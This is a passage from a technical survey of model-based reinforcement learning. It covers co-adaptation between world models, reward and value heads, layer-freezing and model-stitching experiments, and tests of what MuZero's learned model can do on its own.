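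Talvitie noted that the tighter bound suggests an alternative to this one-way scheme, in which the parameters of both models "could be adapted together" to reduce the hallucinated reward error. The predictron, MuZero's forerunner, is arguably an attempt to do this. Talvitie also expected joint adaptation to be difficult, because reward sequences may be much harder to learn from than state sequences, especially when rewards are rare.

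### Later work on scoring imagined states

Value functions have the same problem with impossible states. *Mitigating Value Hallucination in Dyna-Style Planning via Multistep Predecessor Models* (Aminmansour, Jafferjee, Talvitie and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that update their values using imagined transitions. If the model imagines a state that the agent can't reach, real experience never corrects that state's value, and the error can spread to the values of real states.

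They tested this in a grid world with a goal in the centre and a border of unreachable squares. Their model was perfect except that it let the agent step into the border, and every value started at 1, the reward for reaching the goal. Methods that updated the values of real states towards those of imagined states learned poorly, and their agents kept heading for the border. The successful methods ran the model backwards from real states, so that only real states served as targets. This keeps the scores of impossible states out of the targets, whereas the remedy in Shooter trains those scores to be useful. They added the flaw to this model deliberately, but with learned models the methods that relied on imagined values also did worse than an agent with no model in two of three standard tasks.

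This can also happen with possible states. Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found that when agents learn from short imagined rollouts, some states appear only at the last step. Training uses the values of these states as targets but never updates them, and the resulting overestimates can spread to all the other values.

Many recent agents still learn rewards from real data and apply them to imagined states. *WMPO* (2025) does this for robots, using a success detector trained on real trajectories. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) also learns its reward model from recorded data, although it trains its value head on imagined rollouts. Shooter's errors were missed hits, but *WoVR* (2026) warns that model errors accumulated over long rollouts can also produce false signs of success, which the policy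 then learns to seek.

Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Perception into Imagination*, use a scheme similar to Talvitie's with a much larger agent that searches mazes for targets. They replay recorded actions in the world model for 15 steps and train the reward head to predict the rewards those actions actually earned. A stop-gradient keeps this loss from changing the rest of the world model, so again only the reward head adapts.

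This loss had mixed effects when it was the only change to the reward head. The average return rose from 18.09 to 20.83 in one maze task, fell from 23.37 to 18.98 in another, and showed no clear change in a third. Li and colleagues' best agent also gave the reward head a running estimate of the target's position, and reached 30.37 in the task where the loss alone had lowered the return. They did not test the position estimate without the loss, so it isn't clear how much the loss contributed. Training on imagined states may not help much if the reward head lacks the information it needs to predict the reward.

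Parallel rollouts can also test a finished pair of modules. *Rollback* (2026) replayed the actions from eight failed robot attempts in its world model, five times each, and the reward model reported success in none of the 40 rollouts. This is evidence against false successes, but a reward model that never reported success would also pass, as would Shooter's perfect rule on a set of misses. *DREAMSTEER* (2026) found a correlation of 0.66 between a value model's scores for real clips and its scores for imagined versions of them. Either module could cause a mismatch in such a test.

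## Freezing, retraining and swapping parts of a network

The method of freezing some parts of a trained network and retraining the rest comes from image classification. Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014), in *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*, used it to find out which layers learn features useful for other tasks. They also found that a network can lose accuracy when some of its layers have to relearn a task the whole network had already learned.

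### Retraining the top of an image classifier

They randomly split the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, into halves A and B of about 645,000 pictures each, and trained an eight-layer network on each half. They then copied the first *n* layers of a trained network, froze them, and trained new, randomly initialised layers on top. They did this in two ways for every *n* from 1 to 7. In a "transfer" network, the frozen layers came from network A and the new layers were trained to classify B. In a "selffer" network, the frozen layers came from network B, so the new layers were trained on the same task as the layers they replaced.

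The original network reached an accuracy of 0.625 on held-out pictures. Selffer networks with one or two frozen layers did just as well, but those with three to six did worse, especially those with four and five. Accuracy was nearly back to the original level at six layers and stayed there at seven. The drop disappeared when the copied layers could learn along with the new ones.

The drop in the middle is odd because the original upper layers had reached 0.625 on top of the same frozen layers. Yosinski and colleagues replaced them with new layers of the same size and trained these on the same pictures, but training did not produce an equally good solution. They attribute this to fragile co-adaptation, meaning that neighbouring layers had adjusted to each other during joint training in a way that the upper layers could not relearn alone. The problem fades close to the output because there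 is less to relearn.

A new head that does badly on frozen features therefore doesn't show that the features lack the necessary information. The selffer network measures how much of the loss comes from relearning. Writing BnB for the selffer network and AnB for the transfer network,

acc(base) − acc(AnB) = [acc(base) − acc(BnB)] + [acc(BnB) − acc(AnB)].

The first bracket is the drop in performance from relearning the same task on frozen layers, and the second is the further drop from using features learned for a different task. The first accounted for most of the total drop at layers 3 to 5, and the second accounted for most of it at layers 6 and 7. Without the control, one would probably have attributed the whole drop at layer 4 to overly specialised features.

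Each network took 9.5 days to train on one graphics processor, so there were few runs per layer. The control also depends on the training procedure, since a better optimiser might shrink the drop even if the frozen features stayed the same.

A later result complicates the idea that middle layers depend on the particular layers they were trained with. *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (2021) describes image classifiers that differ only in their random initial weights. The lower layers of one could be joined to the upper layers of another at any depth, with a small trained layer in between, and the combined network lost very little accuracy. If the upper layers relied on quirks of their own lower layers, this should fail in the middle. The two experiments used different data, but a simpler difference is that stitching keeps the trained upper layers and only translates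 their input, while the selffer network has to learn its upper layers from scratch. The 2014 drop may therefore be due more to the difficulty of learning the upper layers than to their dependence on particular lower layers.

Relearning was easy near the output of the image classifiers, but it may be harder for a value head, even though it also sits near the output. The targets for a value head usually depend on its own earlier outputs, whereas a classifier's labels never change.

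### Swapping encoders and controllers between agents

Reinforcement learning researchers have swapped trained modules between agents. In the car-racing experiment described earlier, an affine map made encoders and controllers from different agents compatible.

*R3L* presents another way to make the parts compatible. It replaces each latent vector *x* with a list of its similarities to the latent vectors of a chosen set of observations, called anchors:

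z = [cos(x, a₁), cos(x, a₂), …, cos(x, a_d)].

The cosine depends only on the angle between two vectors, so rotating the latent space or doubling every vector leaves *z* unchanged, though adding the same vector to every latent state changes it. Two encoders that differ only by a rotation therefore give a controller the same input. But the controller has to train on these lists from the start, so the method can't test an existing agent.

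The affine map that Ricciardi and colleagues use works on existing agents. They fit it to matching pairs of images, which they get by replaying the same actions in two versions of the game or by recolouring the images.

The table shows average scores for a few of the combinations. The last two columns give the scores of agents trained as a whole for the same view and task, first with ordinary latent states and then with R3L's similarity lists.

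| Encoder and controller | Joined directly | R3L | Affine map | Whole agent, ordinary | Whole agent, R3L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green grass, controller from green | 175 | 781 | 822 | 829 | 832 |
| Red grass, controller from blue | 22 | 803 | 809 | 854 | 797 |
| Zoomed-out view, controller from green | 152 | 527 | 714 | 872 | 820 |
| Green grass, controller for slow driving | 148 | 268 | 764 | 996 | 624 |

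When the seed or colour changes, both methods score close to the whole agents. Scores drop more with the zoomed-out view, perhaps because the two encoders no longer capture the same details. On the slow-driving task, R3L's whole agents already did badly, so stitching isn't the only cause of the score of 268. The affine map did much better on that task, but its standard deviation was 287, so some of the stitched agents must have failed badly.

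Training on varied images doesn't make modules interchangeable. *R3L* also includes agents trained with a background colour that changed after every episode. These agents scored 839 on green grass when left intact, but combining encoders and controllers from different seeds gave an average score of −67.

### What a fitted map can rule out

If an affine map restores the score, as it did in the racing game, then a faulty module didn't cause the drop, and the controller can't depend much on anything in its old encoder that the map doesn't reproduce.

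A successful swap doesn't show that either module is correct, though, because two agents trained in the same way can learn the same pair of errors. If both dynamics models predict 12 instead of 10 and both value heads subtract 2, the heads are interchangeable.

A failed swap is harder to interpret. It may result from co-adaptation or slight misalignment, the two possible causes in LunarLander. The latent spaces may also be related by something more complicated than an affine map, or one encoder may lack information that the other has. When the LunarLander controller came from a version with weaker gravity, the map only raised the average from −276 to −242.

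The method used to fit the map also matters. Ricciardi and colleagues match one encoder's outputs to the other's without using the reward. The usual method for image classifiers is to freeze both halves and train the map on the task itself. Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, compared the two approaches by stitching together layers of a single network and checking whether each layer came out as most similar to itself, as it should. Matching the outputs directly always picked the right layer, but training on the task did so only 64% of the time in one type of network and 24% in another. Their explanation is that the task-trained map learns to produce inputs that the receiving half never normally gets but that still trigger the right answers.

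In the most extreme case, Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) successfully stitched even clustered random noise into trained image classifiers (*Functional Alignment Can Mislead*). *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* attributes such results to ordinary stitching's failure to account for which input changes each model is invariant to.

A map trained on the value loss to connect a world model to a value head could itself learn to compensate for errors, by turning a bad prediction into whatever input makes the value head output the right value. A map fitted by matching latent states has less room to do this, although it can still correct a constant overshoot in the predictions.

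In one of the few swaps between world models, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026, *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*) joined layers from different dynamics models, each trained on a different frozen vision encoder. Several combinations still planned well, but the connectors were small trained neural networks, which can do more than change coordinates. The agents also had no jointly trained value head.

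### A protocol for a world model and a value head

The same methods could test for co-adaptation between a world model and a value head. One would train at least two agents that differ only in their random seed, keep all the data they collected, and then run four tests:

1. Freeze the world model and train a new value head from scratch.
2. Freeze the encoder and the value head, and train a new dynamics model from scratch. (If the encoder could change, the old head's inputs would change meaning.)
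3. Train a new dynamics model and a new value head together, with the same data and training budget.
4. Swap value heads between the agents, first directly and then through a map fitted by matching latent states.

Every test needs to measure both the agent's return in the real environment and the value function's error on encoded and predicted latent states, because a change in return alone doesn't show which predictions changed.

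The third test, joint retraining, is a control. It is needed because the new modules learn from a fixed record, whereas the original agents chose their own data as they learned. If joint retraining also falls short of the original agent, the record or the training budget may be the problem, and a shortfall in the first two tests can't count as evidence of co-adaptation.

| Result | Likely meaning | What it leaves open |
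|---|---|---|
| A new head does as well as the old one | The frozen latent states contain enough information, and the head is easy to relearn | Whether the world model is accurate |
| A new head does worse, but joint retraining succeeds | The old head used information that a new head can't easily learn to use | Whether a better training method would close the gap |
| A new dynamics model predicts latent states better, but the agent does worse | The old head had adapted to the old model's errors | Whether a new head would fix it |
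| A direct swap fails, but a mapped swap works | Coordinate mismatch | Whether both agents share the same errors |
| A mapped swap also fails | Co-adaptation, or a map that is too simple | Which of the two |
| One head does badly with every world model | A fault in that head | Whether its own world model hides the fault |

A successful new head is weak evidence that the world model is accurate, as the example of the two cancelling errors shows. If the world model stays frozen, the new head still receives 12 for a situation worth 10, and it can learn to output 10 there, just as the old one did. The agent then recovers fully because the new head compensates for the same error.

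In the second test, the result depends on the loss. If the new dynamics model is trained to match the encoding of the real next state, it learns to predict 10. The frozen head turns this into 8, which exposes the compensation. If the model is instead trained on the value loss through the frozen head, it learns to predict 12 again, because the head turns 12 into 10. A researcher who used only the value loss would see a perfect recovery and might conclude that both modules were fine.

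The swaps also allow an estimate of the interaction effect. Let S(m, v) be the return of an agent with world model *m* and value head *v*. For two seeds,

I = S(m₁, v₁) + S(m₂, v₂) − S(m₁, v₂) − S(m₂, v₁).

Suppose the original agents score 900 and 860 and the direct swaps score 200 and 240, so I = 1,320. If a map raises the swaps to 800 and 820, I falls to 140. Coordinate mismatch accounts for the 1,180 points the map recovered, and the remaining 140 could come from co-adaptation or from an imprecise map. If one head were worse than the other, it would lower the scores with both world models, and the difference would cancel in this formula.

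The map also needs testing on predictions that both world models make from the same start and the same actions. The car-racing experiments didn't need this test because their controller had no dynamics model and received only encoded observations. A planner's value head mostly scores predicted latent states, which in MuZero often lie in a different region from encoded ones. A map fitted only on encoded observations could fail in that region for reasons unrelated to the value head.

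### How much of this researchers have done

No published study appears to have run this full protocol on a dynamics model and a value head trained together. The direct evidence for fragile co-adaptation comes from image classifiers, and the best evidence on alignment comes from encoders and controllers. But a few studies have run parts of the protocol on agents with world models.

The closest study is *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*, by Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026). They reproduced five agents that alternate between collecting real experience, updating a world model and improving a policy inside it. They then froze each agent's final world model and trained a new policy from scratch inside it, using that agent's learning method. Pong scores run from −21 to 21.

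In a separate experiment, they extended each agent's training by 50%, either continuing to update the world model or freezing it at the end of normal training. The existing policy kept learning in both cases.

| Agent | Original agent | New policy, frozen model | Old policy continues, model updates | Old policy continues, model frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | −5.5 | −20.9 | 1.0 | −21.0 |
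| DIAMOND | 19.7 | −9.6 | 20.8 | 11.4 |
| TWISTER | 17.7 | −13.3 | 21.0 | 8.8 |
| Simulus | 20.8 | −11.6 | 14.8 | 18.9 |
| STORM | 18.7 | −21.0 | 20.4 | 20.0 |

All five new policies did far worse than the originals. Lu and colleagues repeated the test with four of the agents on 26 Atari games, and the new policy scored lower in 22 to 26 games, depending on the agent.

Comparing the second and last columns is more informative. With STORM, a new policy trained in a frozen model got the worst possible score, while an old policy that continued training in a frozen model reached 20.0. Simulus shows the same pattern, and DIAMOND and TWISTER show a weaker version. These models seem good enough to keep training a policy that already plays well, but not to train one from scratch. Lu and colleagues suggest that the model may mostly add variations on experience close to what the current policy does,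 while new real data keep correcting the model. The freezing results only partly support this, since Simulus did no worse with a frozen model.

Lu and colleagues also ran something like a swap test. The generated video looked consistent when the original policies played inside their own world models. With a substitute policy trained separately in the real game, the ball disappeared, reversed direction for no reason or passed through a paddle, and in one model the paddle stopped responding properly to actions. The substitute policy took ordinary images as input, so coordinate mismatch can't explain these failures.

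These low scores shouldn't be treated as another case of fragile co-adaptation, because the frozen model generated the new policy's training data, and the policy learned from the model's mistakes. In the selffer networks, the new layers learned from real pictures with correct labels. The models are responsible for at least part of the problem. With an extra training loss on the ball's appearance, four of the five models produced better policies under a common test, by 5.8 to 12.0 points on average. Lu and colleagues chose the strength of this loss using the same test, which probably exaggerates the improvement. Separating the effect of the model's mistakes from the difficulty of relearning would require training a new policy on the frozen model's latent states but with real experience, which the study doesn't do. The main comparison also used only one training run per agent, and the study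 never freezes a value head or swaps modules between seeds.

In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) removed the reward, value and policy heads from TD-MPC2 and planned with its frozen encoder and dynamics model. To replace the heads, they trained a small network to decode the physical state from the latent state, and scored each plan by its distance from a goal, such as an upright pole.

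If the original agent had trained on exact positions and velocities, this worked about as well as the original controller, with returns of about 900 out of 1,000 on two tasks that involve swinging up a pole. Agents trained on camera images had also solved these tasks with their own heads, but reached only about 550 and 400 without them. After 30 steps, their predicted latent states were almost unrelated to the encodings of what really happened. Both kinds of agent succeeded on a third task, reaching for a target with a two-jointed arm, where looking one step ahead was enough.

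Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider conclude that the jointly trained heads compensate for inaccurate dynamics. This is broadly true, but it needn't mean that the errors cancel. The original controller plans only three steps ahead and uses the value head to estimate the return beyond that. Without the value head, the planner had to look 20 to 50 steps ahead to swing up the pole, which gave prediction errors far more time to grow. The value head may have helped by making long predictions unnecessary. Training a new value head on the same frozen model, and again planning three steps ahead, would help to settle this, but they replaced the heads instead of retraining them.

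One older experiment does train a new value function on a frozen dynamics model. *Mismatched No More* (2021) trains a dynamics model jointly with a policy, and the model ends up too optimistic about what the agent's actions will achieve. The paper then reuses this model for three other tasks, training a new agent on each with Q-learning, which learns a value for every action. On two tasks, the new agents did about as well as agents trained on the true dynamics. On the third, a difficult task similar to the original one, only the agents trained on the learned model succeeded. A test that scored dynamics models by how well a new value function learns from them would therefore have rated this model above the true dynamics.

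## MuZero: what its learned model can do without its partners

MuZero plays Go, chess and shogi at a superhuman level without access to the rules. When Schrittwieser and colleagues introduced it, it also had the best average score of any agent on 57 Atari games. All of its parts train together, so we can't tell from its scores alone what its model has learned. Several groups have tested MuZero by replacing its model, value head or policy and leaving the rest unchanged.

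### Three functions and one loss

MuZero consists of three functions:

s⁰ = h(o₁, …, o_t)

rᵏ, sᵏ = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ)

pᵏ, vᵏ = f(sᵏ).

The encoder *h* turns the observations so far into a latent state. The dynamics function *g* takes a latent state and an action and outputs a reward and the next latent state, so it serves as both dynamics model and reward model. The prediction function *f* outputs a value and a policy *p*, which gives each action a probability. The superscript *k* is the number of imagined steps from the current observation.

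Training replays a stretch of recorded play. The encoder processes the observations up to time *t*, and *g* runs forward *K* steps (five in the original agent) with the actions the agent really took. The loss adds up the errors at every step:

L = Σₖ [ ℓʳ(u_t₊ₖ, rᵏ) + ℓᵛ(z_t₊ₖ, vᵏ) + ℓᵖ(π_t₊ₖ, pᵏ) ] + λ‖θ‖².

Here *k* runs from 0 to *K*, *u* is the observed reward, π is the set of action probabilities that the search recommended at that moment, and the last term keeps the weights small. On Atari, the value target is

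z_t = u_t₊₁ + γu_t₊₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹u_t₊ₙ + γⁿν_t₊ₙ,

where ν is the search's own value estimate *n* steps later. In board games the target is the final result.

The gradients pass back through *f* and *g* to the encoder, but no loss term compares a predicted latent state with the encoding of the real observation at that step. Schrittwieser and colleagues left out such a term on purpose, so that the agent could "invent, internally, the rules or dynamics" that make planning most accurate. *Cost-Driven Representation Learning for Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control* (2026) studies methods like MuZero in linear systems and describes this implicit learning of dynamics as one of their defining features.

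On MountainCar, de Vries and colleagues found that predicted latent states fell in a separate region from encoded ones. The encoder still placed real states close together when the car could move quickly between them, although every training signal came from rewards. The separation isn't necessarily harmful, because *f* trains on predicted latent states as well as encoded ones and can learn to handle both.

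### How the search uses all three

MuZero chooses its moves by Monte Carlo tree search, which grows a tree of imagined futures one latent state at a time. Each simulation starts from the encoded current state. At every latent state *s* it takes the action with the highest

Q(s, a) + c × P(s, a) × √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a)),

until it reaches an action that the search hasn't tried there. *Q* is the average return found so far, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. *P* is the policy's probability for the action, known as the policy prior. N(s, a) counts how often the search has taken that action, N(s) is the total over all actions, and *c* starts at about 1.25 and rises slowly.

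The dynamics function then predicts the new latent state, and *f* gives it a value. For a path of *l* steps, the simulation's return is

G = r¹ + γr² + … + γˡ⁻¹rˡ + γˡvˡ.

The search updates the average for each action along the path, using the part of the return that follows it. After 50 simulations on Atari, or 800 in board games, MuZero favours the actions the search tried most often.

The policy prior strongly influences which futures enter the search tree. Suppose there are four actions, one of which keeps an average value of 0.6, and an untried action has a *Q* of 0. If every action has a prior of 0.25, the search tries another one after about six simulations. If the other three have priors of only 0.01, the search doesn't try any of them until roughly 2,000 simulations, far more than an Atari agent runs. MuZero rules out illegal moves only at the root of the tree. Deeper down, it avoids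 them by relying on the policy to give almost no probability to moves that never occurred in training.

### The model without the value head

*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) tested how well the encoder and dynamics function predict rewards by themselves. The study trained 30 agents on Cart Pole, 30 on a version of Lunar Lander without randomness, and 20 on the Atari game Breakout, and saved each agent's weights at several points in training.

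They started from a real state, ran the same *h* actions in the environment and in the model, and compared the discounted rewards:

error = |Σₖ γᵏuₖ − Σₖ γᵏrₖ|, with k from 0 to h − 1.

The value head is not involved in this. MuZero's loss also has separate targets for rewards and values, so a wrong reward raises the loss even if an error in the value head would cancel it. These reward errors are therefore hard to explain as compensation for errors in the value head.

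Jinke He and colleagues first tested the learned model on actions chosen by the agent's own search, the policy that had collected its training data. Errors were close to zero over short horizons but grew steadily with the number of steps, even within the 10 steps (5 in Breakout) used in training. They conclude that the model isn't fully value equivalent even for this policy. Voelcker and colleagues proved in 2025 that MuZero's value loss can favour a wrong value function when outcomes are random, but that can't explain reward errors here because these environments are deterministic.

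They then tested every possible action sequence of a fixed length (eight steps in Cart Pole, four in the others) and ranked the sequences by how likely the agent was to choose them. Less likely sequences had larger errors in all three environments and throughout training. The pattern seemed to become clearer with more training, possibly because the policy became more deterministic.

Unlikely sequences include many that no sensible policy would choose, so He and colleagues also tested each saved model on the same agent's policies from other points in training. Each model's error was smallest on the policy from the same point in training as the model. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early models made large errors on later, better policies. Searching more deeply in such a model may not help the agent find a better policy, because the model can't predict that policy's rewards.

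The pattern was weaker in Breakout, perhaps because five steps are too few for different policies to earn noticeably different rewards. When He and colleagues repeated this matrix test over 50 steps in all three environments, the errors were much larger and the mismatch between models and policies was more pronounced.

Only actions pass from one saved agent to another in this test, so coordinate mismatch can't cause these errors. A late model also did worse on early policies from the same training run than on its own policy. One reason may be that the test started from states that the late policy reaches, where an early policy's actions may be unusual. The agents for Cart Pole and Lunar Lander also kept only their 500 most recent games for training.

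### Taking away the value head and the policy prior

To test how far the learned model could support planning, He and colleagues replaced the modules around it. They estimated the value of each new latent state by playing random actions inside the model instead of using the value head. The horizon was 16 steps in Cart Pole, 128 in Lunar Lander and 32 in Breakout. They ran this search with the policy prior and with a uniform prior, which gives every action the same probability. They repeated both versions with the true simulator in place of the learned model.

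With a uniform prior, MuZero's learned model supported some useful planning in Cart Pole, though far less than the simulator did. In Lunar Lander and Breakout, this unguided search failed completely.

With the policy prior and enough simulations, planning in the learned model beat the policy network alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, but the gain was small compared with the gain from planning in the simulator. In Breakout, planning in the learned model with the prior couldn't beat the policy network. Full MuZero's search did, so its advantage there seems to depend on the value head.

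A good policy prior helps any search by directing it toward good actions. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, however, switching from a uniform prior to the policy prior helped search with the learned model more than search with the simulator. This suggests that the prior has an additional benefit when the model is imperfect, though the difference did not appear in Breakout.

He and colleagues propose that the policy prior keeps the search on actions for which the model is accurate. They checked this in Cart Pole agents after 2,000 training steps. With the policy prior, the search stayed closer to the actions that the policy favoured than it did with the uniform prior, and the model made smaller errors on the futures the search explored. This supports their explanation, but they report the check for only one environment and one stage of training.

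The failure of unguided search is harder to interpret because random play both takes the model through unfamiliar actions and runs it much further ahead than in training, up to 128 steps instead of 10 in Lunar Lander. The simulator results show that a correct model makes this kind of search more useful, at least in Cart Pole, but not how much of the learned model's failure comes from unfamiliar actions and how much from the longer horizon.

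### What planning contributes

MuZero plays well despite its limited model partly because much of the benefit of planning comes during training. In *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) trained variants of MuZero on eight tasks, including Atari games, simulated robots, small-board Go and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. They varied whether the agent used a full tree search to compute its training targets, to choose actions while collecting data, and to choose actions in the final test. The scores are medians, on a scale where an untrained policy gets 0% and full MuZero gets 100%.

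| Search for targets | Search for collecting data | Search in the final test | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step | No | No | 46.7% |
| Full | No | No | 68.5% |
| One step | Yes | No | 66.7% |
| Full | Yes | No | 90.3% |
| Full | Yes | Yes | 100% |

Better targets alone add about 22 points and better data alone adds about 20, which together nearly equal the gain from using both. Search during the final test adds only about 10 points, although it was crucial in Go and in Acrobot, where the agent swings up a double pendulum. A trained MuZero agent can therefore score well on many tasks with little use of its model during the final test. Schrittwieser and colleagues likewise found that MuZero played Atari games well using only its policy network.

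The model may also help by improving the latent states that the other modules use. He and colleagues suggest this, and Anand, Walker and colleagues (2021) provide some evidence for it in *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models*. They tested agents on new levels of 16 video games. An agent that learned action values without a model scored 0.36. Training it to predict rewards and values five steps ahead raised its score to 0.45 without any planning. MuZero scored 0.50.

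Hamrick and colleagues also replaced the learned model with the true simulator in trained agents. With the usual tree search, this raised the median score by only about 2 percentage points. The score more than doubled in Ms. Pacman, but the simulator included information the agent couldn't see about when the ghosts would stop being edible.

Hamrick and colleagues then replaced the tree search with breadth-first search, which tries every action at one depth before going deeper and doesn't use the policy prior. Any amount of this search made performance drop drastically, even with the simulator. In Sokoban, which has five actions, five simulations try each action once. Picking the action with the highest value did much worse than following the policy network. Since the simulator predicted the outcomes correctly, they attribute the drop to the value head, which seems to make large errors after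 actions that the policy rarely takes.

### How the search tolerates wrong latent states

The search also averages many predictions, which can hide errors in any one of them. *Demystifying MuZero Planning* trained MuZero with an extra decoder that turns latent states back into pictures of the game. It used two board games (9×9 Go and Gomoku, also called five in a row) and three Atari games (Breakout, Ms. Pacman and Pong).

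In the board games, the decoded stones were still accurate after a few imagined steps but blurry after 20. The Atari pictures got worse sooner, especially for small moving objects, and in Breakout the ball was missing even before the dynamics function was applied.

A latent state can give an accurate value even when it doesn't decode to a clear image. In Gomoku, the search often continued past the end of a game or placed a stone on an occupied point. The decoder produced blurred images for these impossible positions, but the predicted values stayed accurate for about 10 steps after the game had ended, possibly because MuZero's training includes steps past the end of a game.

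To see what averaging does, write the value from one simulation as μ + δ, where μ is the correct value and δ is the error. The average over *n* simulations is then

μ + (δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δₙ) / n.

Averaging value estimates cancels their errors if half are +0.2 and half are −0.2, but if all are +0.2, the average is still off by 0.2 after any number of simulations. In Go, values averaged over 15 or 30 imagined steps had much smaller errors than single values, because overestimates and underestimates partly cancelled. In Pong, averaging made no clear difference, but the errors stayed within limits.

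These errors are differences between the value head's outputs for predicted and encoded latent states of the same position. If the value head were wrong by the same amount for both, the error would be zero. The errors therefore measure how much the dynamics function changes the value estimates, but not whether those estimates are correct.

Larger searches are a harder test of the learned model because they go deeper. More simulations made the agents stronger in Go and Gomoku but no different in Pong. In Breakout and Ms. Pacman, performance fell once the search reached thousands of simulations. Schrittwieser and colleagues had found a similar contrast between Go and Atari. In Go, the learned model matched a perfect one even with 10 seconds of search per move, about 100 times as long as in training. On Atari, the benefit of more search levelled off at around 100 simulations.

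### Co-adaptation or too little data

There are two main explanations for the model's poor performance outside its usual setting. The model, policy and value head may have co-adapted during joint training. Or the agent may have collected too little data on actions its policy avoids, in which case a model trained separately on the same data would also fail on those actions.

The results of He et al. on unlikely action sequences favour the data explanation. Each test keeps the encoder and dynamics function fixed and changes only the actions, and the errors grow as the actions become less familiar. The matrix of models and policies also fits this explanation, because its errors are smaller on the diagonal. If a search exploits errors in its own model, it should tend to choose actions whose rewards that model overestimates, which would make the diagonal errors larger.

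The breadth-first search results support the same conclusion. With the simulator, the value head worked well when the policy prior guided the search and failed when the search tried unusual actions. If it had merely adapted to a faulty dynamics model, it should have done badly with the simulator in both searches. In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, the final models also made larger errors on positions from games early in training than on positions from recent games. Pictures decoded from the encoder's latent states were worse for the early positions even before the dynamics function had predicted anything.

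The success of the simulator swap doesn't rule out compensating errors. With a simulator, the value head evaluates encodings of real observations, which it also trained on. A flexible value head could evaluate those correctly and still compensate for the dynamics function's errors on predicted latent states, as in the earlier example where it outputs 10 for a predicted state of 12. The swap removes the predicted states, so it can't reveal this compensation.

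Some of the other results fit both explanations. Predicted latent states can drift because of co-adaptation, different coordinates or an inaccurate dynamics function. Unguided search removes the value head, adds unfamiliar actions and lengthens the horizon at once. The model works better with its own policy prior, which could reflect co-adaptation or only that the two learned from the same narrow data.

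The data explanation accounts for most of what researchers have measured directly. One could test it by training a separate reward-predicting model on a MuZero agent's recorded games, with no value or policy loss. If that model did just as badly on unlikely actions, joint training would not be the cause. One could also keep MuZero's joint loss but add recorded games with more varied actions, and see whether the errors shrink.

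### Adding a consistency loss

He and colleagues caution that their conclusions may not apply to agents with additional losses. Their Breakout agents used the code of EfficientZero, a successor to MuZero, without its improvements, which include a consistency loss. According to *UniZero* (2024), another small network transforms the predicted and encoded latent states, and this loss rewards a small angle between the results rather than a small squared distance. *EfficientZero V2* (2024) keeps this loss.

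The consistency loss clearly improves play when data are scarce. In *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (2021), which introduced EfficientZero, removing this loss gave much poorer results in every game tested. Anand and colleagues found that a similar loss, which trains MuZero to predict its own future latent states, raised the average score on new game levels from 0.50 to 0.64. A loss for reconstructing images raised it to 0.57.

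Anand and colleagues also trained a decoder on plain MuZero's latent states, using a stop-gradient so that the decoder's training did not affect those states. In Chaser, a maze game, the decoder could locate the player's character precisely at the current step but not after five imagined steps. When MuZero was trained with the image loss, the decoder could still locate the character after those steps.

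But the extra losses don't replace varied data. They helped a lot when Anand and colleagues trained on 100 or more levels of each game, but barely helped with only 10. On robot-arm tasks with new goals, adding the image loss made little difference, changing the success rate from 26.5% to 25.0% after training on 10 tasks and from 17.7% to 18.5% after training on 45. Anand and colleagues suspect that the training tasks' data were too narrow to teach a model that works for other tasks.

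The consistency loss doesn't always make the predicted latent states similar to the encoded ones. In *LightZero* (2023), they remained fairly dissimilar for tic-tac-toe. The loss's effect on play also varies. In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, adding it made the decoded Breakout images much clearer and raised the score in three of four settings, but in Go it raised playing strength in two settings and lowered it in two.

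*Rollout-Decoded Reconstruction for Long-Horizon Prediction in Latent World Models* (2026) gives another reason not to judge a model by its latent error. It studies models trained with a decoder. Over long rollouts, their predicted latent states ended up about as far from the correct encodings as the encodings of unrelated states are from each other. Drift is therefore not limited to agents like MuZero that learn only from rewards, values and policies.

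*VPFlow* (2026) tests the alternative to latent matching more directly, with agents that learn from recorded data to reach goals. It trains the dynamics model so that the value function gives the right value for each predicted latent state, without requiring that state to match the encoded one. Over 16 imagined steps, this produced larger latent errors than the comparison method but smaller value errors, and the agent still reached its goal. The value error is again the difference between the value function's outputs for predicted and encoded latent states, so it can't reveal a mistake that affects both. Reaching the goal is better evidence that the dynamics model and value function work together, but it doesn't show how the dynamics model would do with another value function.

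Nobody seems to have repeated He and colleagues' tests of unlikely actions and unguided search on EfficientZero or a similar agent. The closest evidence comes from the Atari agents in *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, which trained with a consistency loss and still made larger errors on positions from early games. This suggests that the model still depends on the policy that gathered its data, even when the loss ties its predictions to real observations.

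## When the joint loss itself favours a wrong model or value function

Narrow data accounts for most of the errors measured in MuZero's model, so more varied data should reduce them. But some errors would remain with any amount of data. Voelcker and colleagues proved in their 2025 paper that when a model's predictions are random, the usual joint losses can be lowest for a wrong model or value function, even if the networks could represent the right one exactly. Training then moves towards the wrong one. This differs from the earlier example of two cancelling errors, where the faulty pair had the same loss as the correct pair rather than a lower one.

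### A family of losses with two settings

Several agents train on losses of the same form. Take a recorded sequence of actions, run the model forward *m* steps from the real starting state, and call the predicted state ŝ. Call the real state after the same *m* actions s. The loss is

L = E[(v(ŝ) − y)²], with y = r₁ + γr₂ + … + γᵇ⁻¹r_b + γᵇv̄(s⁺).

The target y consists of the b rewards the agent received after s plus the discounted value of s⁺, the real state it then reached. This value comes from v̄, a slowly updated copy of the value head, and a stop-gradient keeps the target fixed. If b = 0, the target is the value of s. With m = 2 and b = 1, the model imagines two steps and the value head scores the result. The target is then the reward from the third real step plus the discounted value of the state after it.

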